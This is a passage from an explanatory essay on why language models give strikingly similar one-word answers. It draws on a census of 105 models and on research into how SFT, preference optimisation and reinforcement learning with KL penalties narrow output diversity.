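Parikh repeated the whole census this way, and some of the most unusual models turned out to be thoroughly ordinary. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, had the fifth-highest score at temperature 1, with 3.04 bits and an average of four different answers in eight runs. At temperature 0 it fell to 0.94 bits, the lowest score of all 105 models. Hermes 4 70B lost 1.85 bits and DeepSeek v3.2 lost 1.20. Phi-4 lost nearly two bits as well but, at 3.32, remained the most unusual model, so it seems to combine rare favourites with a wide spread. (Some of its rare answers were simply wrong. In a sample of 22 answers that no other model gave, Parikh judged 15 to be valid, and most of the others were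 outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.)

This test proves little about Fable 5. The gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 was still 0.47 bits in the repeat run, but Claude models ignore a requested temperature of 0, so Parikh had in effect run the same experiment twice. Scoring only each model's most frequent answer in each category gives better evidence. On that measure Fable 5 has 1.81 bits and Sonnet 5 has 1.08. Removing the spread in each model's answers widens the gap, as we should expect if Fable 5 really has different favourites.

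The most-frequent-answer score also has a weakness, because eight runs may not reveal the favourite answer of a model whose answers vary widely. WizardLM-2 scores 1.95 bits this way, about twice its greedy score, probably because its most likely answer often wasn't the most frequent one in so few runs. This matters much less for a model as repetitive as Fable 5.

### How much all models agree

Disagreements between models from the same family are small in the context of the whole census. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer makes up at least 80% of the 105 models' answers. The Sahara makes up 99% of answers for deserts, Everest 96% for mountains, the hammer 95% for tools and oak 95% for trees. In the median category, the most common answer makes up 58%. Models split more in a few categories with no obvious best example. Honesty, the most common virtue, makes up only 23% of answers, and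 the most common country makes up 31%.

When asked to pick any word, with no category given, the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 runs (46%). "Apple" came second with 44 runs. Word frequency does not explain this preference, since "serendipity" ranks 113th in ordinary text among the 122 words the models gave. Nor does it explain the answers in most categories. For example, "carrot" made up 92% of the 828 vegetable answers, while "potato" appeared only 4 times despite being the more common word. If models picked answers in proportion to their frequency in text, the leading answers would average 12% rather than the 63% that Parikh observed.

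The 87 models from major developers agree slightly more than the full set, and they chose "serendipity" 49% of the time. A few small models copying larger ones therefore don't explain the agreement either.

Some of this agreement is expected, because people also think of oak before hornbeam. Parikh therefore compared the models' answers in 20 categories with older psychological studies in which American students listed examples, using the first item on each student's list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first tree for 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

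The comparison is rough. The students were a narrow group from around 2004 and were writing lists, and pooling eight answers per model isn't the same as taking one answer per person. But when Parikh gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer, the top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's in the 14 categories with complete human data. Countries were one of the two exceptions. Two thirds of the students named the United States, presumably because they lived there, while the models named it twice in 820 answers.

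### The second most popular answer

Models that avoid the most popular answer tend to choose the same alternative. When a model names an inventor other than Edison, it names Tesla 95% of the time. Mustard makes up 91% of condiment answers other than ketchup, and broccoli makes up 83% of vegetable answers other than carrots.

These percentages could come from only a few models. About 66 answers were something other than carrot, and some 55 of those were broccoli. Seven models that said "broccoli" in all eight runs would be enough to produce that many. Still, seven models that were free to name any vegetable would be unlikely to all choose broccoli by chance.

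Fable 5's choice of mango fits this pattern. Apple accounts for about 83% of the fruit answers in the census. Mango is the most common alternative, with 77% of the remaining answers, or roughly 13% of the total. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, also answered "mango" eight times out of eight. Across all categories, 65% of the distinct answers Fable 5 gave other than the most popular one were the second or third most popular. For Phi-4, at the other extreme, the share was 18%. Fable 5 gave almost no answers that no other model gave.

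To explain many of the differences between siblings, we would therefore need only two or three strong candidates that nearly every model shares, and something that tips each model toward one of them. We do not need a process that could make a model prefer any of a hundred fruits. The five favourite numbers in Bruckner's data also fit this explanation.

### Do relatives resemble each other?

Models from the same family have more in common than unrelated models, but less than the word "family" suggests. Bruckner guessed each model's family by finding the model with the most similar answers. The guess was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% for guessing based on family size. This method identified 19 of the 21 GPT models correctly, but only 7 of the 12 Claude models. The other five Claude models each gave answers closest to those of another developer's model.

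Parikh found almost the same figure with different questions. For 56 of 93 models, or 60%, the most similar model came from the same family. Some of these matches could occur because models in a family give common answers about equally often. To test this, Parikh simulated models that gave the most common, second most common and rarer answers as often as each real model did, but with the specific words redrawn. The simulated models produced 43 matches on average. The difference means that models in a family also share specific rare answers.

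With the same precautions, the test did not identify any of the 5,460 possible pairs of models in the census as unusually close. Parikh attributes this to low statistical power, since two models share too few rare answers across 96 categories for the test to detect a similarity.

A single answer is also weak evidence of which model gave it, and a model's profile is distinctive mainly because many modest differences add up. Bruckner tried to verify models' identities from their answers, and set the threshold so that the test wrongly accepted impostors at the same rate as it wrongly rejected genuine models. That error rate was 23.3% with one question, 10.6% with eight, and 7.3% with all 40.

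A model can also stop resembling the family it came from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's data it was closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama model. Extensive later training apparently replaced the answers it had inherited from Llama 3.3.

### Evidence from longer texts

One-word answers are easy to count, but people mostly use language models for longer texts. The best-known study of agreement in longer texts is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which drew on 26,000 open-ended requests. According to Parikh's summary, the study found that models repeat themselves from one run to the next and that different models produce strikingly similar replies.

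Two long replies almost never match word for word, so Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two replies count as alike if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold. However, replies to the same request share a subject, and this alone makes their embeddings similar.

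In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters and found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers crossed the threshold. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, so their result reduces the original finding without overturning it. The One-Word Census doesn't have this problem because it checks whether single words match exactly, but it can't show whether two models would write the same story.

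Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite result in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right for 97.1% of texts it had not seen before, while random guessing would give 20%. Most of the differences it detected were in how often each model used particular words, and they remained detectable after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

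Models that agree about oak can still be easy to tell apart by their prose. A long reply contains hundreds of small choices of wording, and a slight preference in each is enough for a classifier, just as 40 questions identified a model far better than one did. The five sources in the classifier test came from five different companies, so the 97.1% score shows that models from different developers write recognisably different prose. The test didn't measure how well the same method would separate Fable 5 from Sonnet 5.

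## What the base model supplies and later training fixes

If nearly every model picks from the same two or three candidates, the candidates probably come from something the models share, most likely pretraining text. Parikh tested this on open models by reading token probabilities before and after post-training. For each census category, Parikh checked which of the six or so leading answers had the highest probability in a base model. That answer was the census favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model. Picking one of six at random would match the favourite 17% of the time.

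Much of the ranking is therefore in place before assistant training begins. Some of it may come from example instructions, which the Olmo 3 base models saw during midtraining, rather than from ordinary text. In the other third or so of categories, the base model leans toward a different candidate, which leaves room for models to differ.

### Why common words don't win

The census answers are far more concentrated than they would be if base models just favoured common words, which would be the simplest explanation. In Parikh's frequency test, only 14 of 96 categories had a leading answer that was also the most common word among the models' answers. Frequency has some influence on which answers turn up at all, and within a category, more common words tend to be given more often (an average correlation of 0.30). But how far the leading answer dominates is almost unrelated to how common the word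 is (a correlation of 0.08 across categories). The test even favoured the frequency explanation, because it counted every use of a word, so "orange", for example, was counted as a colour as well as a fruit.

The training text could still explain the preference. Pretraining teaches a model how likely a word is in a particular context, and "potato" can be common in recipes without being what people write after "a vegetable, such as". The frequency test measured only how common the word is. A proper test would have to count the sentences in which writers give examples of a category.

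### Favourites in base models

A change of prompt can bring out a base model's favourite answer without any change to its weights. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" 100 times. The completions varied, with comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put the assistant-like opening "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of the completions from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river.

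| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

*Each base model's most frequent comparison after the assistant-style opening, with its share of 100 completions.*

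The three models agree about doubt and language but disagree about time, where each has a strong favourite, so strong and conflicting favourites can exist before post-training. The models come from different organisations and had different training data, so we can't tell from the table whether two base models trained on the same text would also disagree.

The favourite also depends on the preceding text. When Fortier and colleagues put three well-known metaphors before the one about time, 82% of completions used "river" and 17% used "thief". With three less conventional metaphors, "river" fell to 27%, and 71% of completions used neither comparison. A base model seems to have several possible favourites for one question, and the surrounding text affects which one appears.

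### What changes at each stage

Parikh asked the published checkpoints of three open models the 96 census questions, 20 times each, to see how post-training affects these leanings.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Entropy (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| | Answers matching the census favourite | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Entropy (bits) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
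| | Answers matching the census favourite | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Entropy (bits) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| | Answers matching the census favourite | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally likely answers, and 1.35 bits to between two and three. Most of the narrowing in Olmo 3.1 32B happens at SFT, and the two later stages together remove only another quarter of a bit. The smaller Olmo follows the same pattern, though DPO contributes more to the narrowing. The entropy of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from 3.41 bits to 2.04 between the base and final versions, the only two Parikh had.

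Tülu 3 is the exception. Its answers lose about one bit of entropy at SFT, but the final version's answers are slightly more varied than the SFT version's and match the census favourite slightly less often. They are nearly as spread out as those of the Olmo base models, so post-training doesn't have to produce a model that always names the same cheese.

Part of the drop in entropy between base and SFT is unrelated to preferences, because a base model often doesn't answer the question. It may follow "Name a cheese" with another quiz question, and such replies count toward its sampled entropy.

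The token probabilities help to separate the two effects because they compare only the six or so candidates. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the census favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 44% at base to 58% after SFT, while its share of the sampled answers rose from 23% to 54%. Much of the larger rise therefore seems to come from learning to give one of the usual answers, and less of it from a stronger preference among them. This split is rough, since the comparison would miss a shift from unusual trees to familiar ones.

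SFT also left the census favourite in first place in 68% of categories, the same share as before. Parikh takes this as support for the view that SFT fixes a model on answers it already ranked highly. But the total would also stay at 68% if the favourite rose to first place in ten categories and lost it in ten others. Those changes would matter more than the total for explaining why siblings differ.

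### Where "serendipity" came from

"Serendipity", the most popular answer to "Pick a word", doesn't seem to have been a favourite of the base model. Parikh gave each version of Olmo 3.1 32B the prompt about 200 times. The base model never produced the word in 199 valid answers, so the word's true rate was probably below 1.5%. After SFT it was the top answer, with 27 of 198 (14%), but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 didn't produce it in 50 tries at any stage.

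"Serendipity" appears in 395 of the 2.15 million examples in Olmo's SFT data. Some of these examples show a model using software tools, including an invented tool that returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). These examples are a plausible source of the answer, but the evidence is only a correlation until someone retrains the model without them. They also can't fully explain the 46% in the census, since the final Olmo model hardly ever gives that answer.

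### Can fine-tuning create a favourite?

Fortier and colleagues tested this by adding chosen metaphors to a small supervised fine-tuning dataset. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 that demonstrated the format of a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the comparisons that the model later favoured for those topics. The trained model still had favourite comparisons for these topics, and the most common one made up 39% of the answers on average.

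They then added one metaphor per topic and trained again. When the added metaphor was already the most frequent one for its topic, its average share rose to 69%. When it was the sixth most frequent, its share reached only 1% to 12%, depending on the topic. An implausible metaphor, such as one calling time a sandwich, had no visible effect. Even after 14 passes through the training data, the model still mostly compared time to a river.

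Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, though their results don't support the second claim as firmly as they state it. The model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies in a dataset of about a thousand examples. A commercial SFT dataset can easily contain the same phrase hundreds of times, although it would also contain far more of everything else.

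Fine-tuning also changed which comparison the model made most often. With the assistant-style opening, base Llama most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to light. After SFT on the format alone, the favourites were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow remained favourites. The prompts were not identical, which could explain some of the change, but the result suggests that training can replace a favourite without including any examples of the new one. Two models fine-tuned from the same base could therefore prefer different cheeses even if neither SFT dataset mentioned cheese.

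Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, make a similar argument about random numbers. They gave 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime below 50, to OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. For each task they began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "Here is the random integer:" to a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening. The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. A base model asked for a digit might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, each task's distribution of answers was almost the same whatever the opening.

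Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. They define the seed as the base model's distribution that lies closest, on average, to the distributions after SFT:

seed = argmin_b (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} MSE(b, s)

Here b is one of the base model's distributions, S is the set of distributions after SFT, and MSE is the mean squared difference between two distributions. The seed was much closer to all the SFT distributions than to the most distant base ones. DPO and RL then moved more probability onto the seed's main peaks, which ended up with about 1.4 times as much probability as in the base model for OLMo 2 and about 1.3 times as much for Tülu 3.

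The researchers pick the seed after seeing where SFT ended up, which weakens their evidence. Among 100 varied distributions, the closest one will often be fairly close even if SFT did not build on it. Their finding that a seed from OLMo 2's base model matches the outcome of Tülu 3's training has the same problem, because they chose that seed by comparing it with Tülu 3. They list predicting the seed in advance as future work. They also found no seed among their 100 openings when they asked for random colours or one-word metaphors, which are closer to the census questions than dice are.

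With enough one-sided examples, SFT can overturn a model's initial leaning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas in which each answer expressed one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. Every training example favoured the same side. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all the questions not used in training, even when the original model had leaned the other way. They also did so on questions about work and family when the training had covered neither.

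That is compatible with the sandwich result. Both sides of a cultural dilemma are reasonable answers that the model could already give, but hardly anyone compares time to a sandwich. It takes little training to switch a model between two plausible answers, such as gouda and cheddar, and more to make it adopt a strange one.

### Disagreement about the stage

Researchers have blamed different training stages for the loss of variety. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO. Liu tested the published versions of Zephyr from its Mistral base, SFT and DPO stages, asking each version each of 200 factual questions ten times and grouping replies with similar wording. The share of questions on which all ten replies fell into one group rose from 0% at base to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

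These percentages represent zero, three and eight questions out of 200. The average number of groups per question is a steadier measure. It fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. The average entropy of the next token supports Liu's view better, since it fell by 0.12 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO. DPO had a clear effect in Zephyr, but SFT also contributed, so "not SFT" is too strong.

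In Tülu 3, Liu found almost no narrowing by the end of training. The average fell from 9.46 groups to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 in the final version. Tülu 3's one-word answers also became slightly more varied again in the later stages. Liu found the strongest narrowing in Qwen3-14B, from 9.26 groups in the base model to 3.58 in the assistant. Qwen published no intermediate version, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the narrowing.

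Models made from the same base can lose output diversity at different stages of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the three lines of Olmo 3 7B models on 15 tasks, from summaries and stories to mathematics. They took 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and hardly changed afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT, then another 23 percentage points at DPO and 5 at RL. RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept 93%.

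Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model after Think's own SFT, when the model had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Further SFT raised this to 62%, even though SFT is usually blamed for reducing diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data explains the increase, because the Think examples came from two teacher models and the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether they included written reasoning, so the number of teachers is a reasonable guess but hasn't been established as the cause.

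When the researchers made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, the answers were no more diverse and were often less accurate, so the loss of diversity is in the models' weights. Some of that loss is desirable because it comes from the models making fewer mistakes. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers compared only correct solutions. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

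| Work | What it compares | Where the variety falls |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | One-word answers | Mostly at SFT; Tülu 3 partly recovers |
| Liu | Wording of factual replies | SFT and DPO in Zephyr; hardly at all in Tülu 3 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Meaning of longer replies | SFT in Think; SFT and DPO in Instruct |
| Fortier and colleagues | Meaning of open-ended replies | Further at DPO, from an already narrow SFT version |

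The results conflict less than the conclusions do. A favourite can be present in the base model, as Fortier et al. and Samanta et al. argue, even if most of the loss of variety comes later. A study of where a favourite comes from therefore doesn't settle when it becomes dominant, or vice versa.

The apparent effect of DPO also depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Fortier and colleagues found that the average similarity between replies to the same open-ended request rose from 0.71 to 0.80 at DPO. But DPO had almost no effect on the entropy of Tülu 3's one-word answers. It could make long replies more alike in tone and layout without changing which tree the model names. Fortier and colleagues left the base models out of this comparison, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from SFT and how much was already in the base model.

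The stage that narrows a model's preferences seems to vary between models, as Tülu 3 and the Instruct line show in different ways. Sibling models that share a base and go through the same sequence of methods can therefore still end up with different preferences, because the data at each stage can change both which option a model favours and how often it picks it.

### Two DeepSeek models

The closest comparison to a controlled one between widely used models with a shared base is between DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, which both descend from the V3 base model. DeepSeek (2025) released V3-0324 in March 2025, and V3.2 followed later that year. In the census, their most frequent answers differ in 40 of 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2's answers included Esperanto and Swahili for a language and the Charleston for a dance.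 Parikh attributes the contrast to training after the base model.

DeepSeek's own documents weaken that attribution if it means post-training. V3-0324 uses the original V3 base. Before making V3.1, DeepSeek continued pretraining that base on 630 billion and then 209 billion tokens, together about a seventh of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. V3.2 starts from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, a later V3.1 release. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes further pretraining in two stages. A 2.1-billion-token warm-up trained a new component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses, and the second stage adjusted all the model's weights to work with it. The two assistants therefore both derive from the original V3 base, but they were post-trained from different weights.

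Sampling temperature is another possible cause of V3-0324's repetitiveness. DeepSeek runs the model at a temperature of 0.3 in its own apps, and its API converts a requested temperature of 1 to a lower value. If the census used a service that does the same, the model would look much more repetitive than it is at temperature 1. For example, if two answers have a logit gap of 1, the model picks the more likely one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% of the time at 0.3. The chance of picking it eight times in a row rises from 8% to about 76%.

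In an earlier version of the census, Parikh repeated some categories with both models on the same host and found the same contrast. This rules out a difference between hosts as the cause, but the shared host could still have lowered the temperature for only one model. The number of differing favourites is also uncertain, because V3.2 averaged 3.6 different answers in eight runs and its most frequent answer was sometimes due to chance.

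Repeating the census at temperature 0 gives firmer evidence. V3-0324's surprisal fell only from 1.61 bits to 1.48, while V3.2's fell from 3.23 to 2.03. The gap between them shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so about two thirds of it came from how widely V3.2 spreads its answers. If both services applied the temperature setting, the remaining third reflects differences in the models' most likely answers, which a change of temperature could not produce. Either the continued pretraining or the post-training could have caused those differences, and testing the V3 and V3.1 base models on the same questions would help to tell which.

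## Why preference optimisation and reinforcement learning narrow the answers

Pretraining and SFT train a model to match the proportions in its training text. Preference optimisation and RL instead train it to give answers that score well, which it can do without any variety. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that when several answers share the top reward, a model can maximise its reward by always giving the same one of them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this loss of variety "distribution collapse" and consider maximising reward alone a flawed objective for fine-tuning a language model.

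Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was when the stage began. The penalty changes which model is optimal, as a short calculation shows.

### The ideal solution

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer distribution π has moved from the reference distribution π_ref:

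KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J, most of the terms cancel and leave

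J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). DPO needs no separate reward model, but according to Lanchantin and colleagues it uses the same objective, so the result also applies to DPO.

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

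log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the logit gap. Suppose gouda and brie start out equally likely, gouda's reward is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. The logit gap goes from 0 to 4, and the trained model names gouda 98% of the time and brie 2%.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
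| 0.02 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 88.1% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

*Share of the better-scoring answer in the ideal solution, for two answers that start out equally likely.*

A reward model trained to predict human judgements will rarely give "gouda" and "brie" exactly equal scores, so the reward gap between them need not reflect anyone's opinion about cheese.

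### When one favourite is the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings even perfect training would produce collapse, because a collapsed model is the optimal solution to the training objective. If so, more data or better exploration would not prevent it. The paper describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

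Many RL tasks, however, give a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one. The reward gap between two correct answers is then zero, so the ideal solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the ideal solution. A reward based only on whether the reply named a cheese would remove the replies that didn't, without creating a favourite cheese or weakening an existing favourite.

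When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β can decide which one ends up more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the first answer starts out about 6.7 times as likely as the second but has a reward of 0.75, compared with 1.0 for the second. The two are equally likely in the ideal solution when β is about 0.13. Counting only these two answers, a β of 0.5 would give the first one 80% of the probability, while a β of 0.05 would give the second one 96%. So two sibling models trained from the same reference model with the same rewards could end up preferring different answers just because they were trained with different values of β.

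*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse". The conclusions seem to conflict because the two papers use "collapse" differently. Under the formula, any answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small, such as 1 in 10⁴³, that no user will ever see the answer.

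### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself can also favour answers that were already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who compare replies tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems more truthful. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

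r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the bias. They use a base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity. Inserting this reward into the formula for the ideal solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Common answers become more common, but the ranking of answers by probability doesn't change.

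To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the reply with the higher probability under a base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

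That is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be more probable under a base model. The estimates also come from the average probability per token in full replies, so they may not apply to the choice between two cheeses. With a β of 0.05, an α of 0.57 would mean an exponent of 12.4, but I don't expect one number to hold across tasks and reward scales.

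The formula shows one way training could multiply a small logit gap between siblings. Suppose, for example, that α/β is 9, which makes the exponent 10. A model that starts at 55% gouda and 45% brie then ends at 88% gouda and 12% brie, while a sibling that starts at 45% gouda ends at 12%.

This assumes that the bias follows each model's own leaning, but with real siblings, the raters' sense of what is familiar doesn't depend on which model wrote the reply. Suppose the same people rate both siblings, and gouda is the more familiar cheese to them by 55 to 45. With α/β still at 9, the first sibling again ends at 88% gouda, but the second now also favours gouda, at 83%. Typicality bias would then make the siblings agree, so it better explains why nearly every model answers "oak" than why two siblings name different cheeses. To make them diverge, the reward would have to depend on the sibling,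 which might happen if a developer built each model's reward model from that model's own base.

### How training picks a winner

The ideal solution doesn't always match what happens in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that gave only one number. Most settled on 1, which was already the base model's likelier answer, but some settled on 2. The ideal solution can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards 1 should have remained the likelier answer.

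A paper from January 2026 looks for the cause in the updates themselves. In RL, a model learns only from the answers it happens to produce, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that picks one answer from a list, and show that the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

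d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward.

Suppose gouda has a probability of 50%, brie 30%, and a reply that isn't a cheese 20%. Both cheeses earn 1 and the other reply earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each cheese has an advantage of 0.2. The update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for gouda and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for brie. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows even though both cheeses earn the same reward, and gouda gets a still larger share of the next update.

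Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable under this kind of training. If every answer the model gives gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation gives no change. In the cheese example, the drift slows as the bad replies disappear. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward the reference distribution. They claim that the equation holds with such a penalty too, but the penalty adds another term, and the optimum derived above has finite odds.

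Their experiments still support the basic mechanism. On a grid with several equally good destinations, agents trained with standard RL went to just one of them in most attempts. When they divided each reward by how often that outcome had appeared in the batch, which cancels the advantage of being common, the agents used all the destinations. This cut the distance from the target distribution by about 90% in the two-dimensional version, but only about 30% in the four-dimensional version.

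Chance can also narrow a model's answers, even when every answer earns the same reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider a model that repeatedly trains on samples of its own output under this condition. If gouda and brie are equally likely, a batch of eight might contain five goudas and three bries, and training on it makes gouda slightly more likely. The next batch comes from the updated model. A shift toward brie was just as likely, so the average change is zero, but a shift in either direction lowers the entropy. Huang and colleagues prove that entropy falls on average over such updates, provided that entropy is concave along each update. This could explain why some of the runs in the previous experiment settled on 2.

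Preference training can therefore reduce variety in traits that nobody scored. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of them were called Astrid. They then trained the model further with DPO, with correctly formatted replies preferred over badly formatted ones. The choice of name had no bearing on the format, yet the personas became less varied. Variety fell more when the model kept generating new training pairs than when the pairs stayed fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own output, which becomes less varied during training.

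### Randomness before and after post-training

If these accounts are right, a post-trained model should exaggerate its base model's leanings. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, three from the Tülu 3 series and one from Meta. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models answered fairly evenly but slightly preferred 7. The post-trained versions strongly preferred 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. Measured by chi-squared, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers.

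Sharpening predicts this pattern, since 7 was already the most likely answer. People also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number, so typicality bias could be contributing.

West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. A perfectly random player would score about 0 in the first game and 71 in the second.

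| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

*Percentage of rounds won minus percentage lost, for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.*

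The base models did best in every column. SFT accounted for more of the decline in hide-and-seek and DPO for more of it in rock-paper-scissors, while the final RL stage never lowered results by more than about five points. DPO clearly made these models more predictable in games, although it barely changed the spread of Tülu 3's one-word answers in Parikh's census.

Post-trained models can vary their answers when they see what they have already said. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, the results were much closer to an even spread, and three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models came closer than the base model. They did this partly by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeated numbers, while the base models' sequences most often contained three, as truly random sequences of this kind do.

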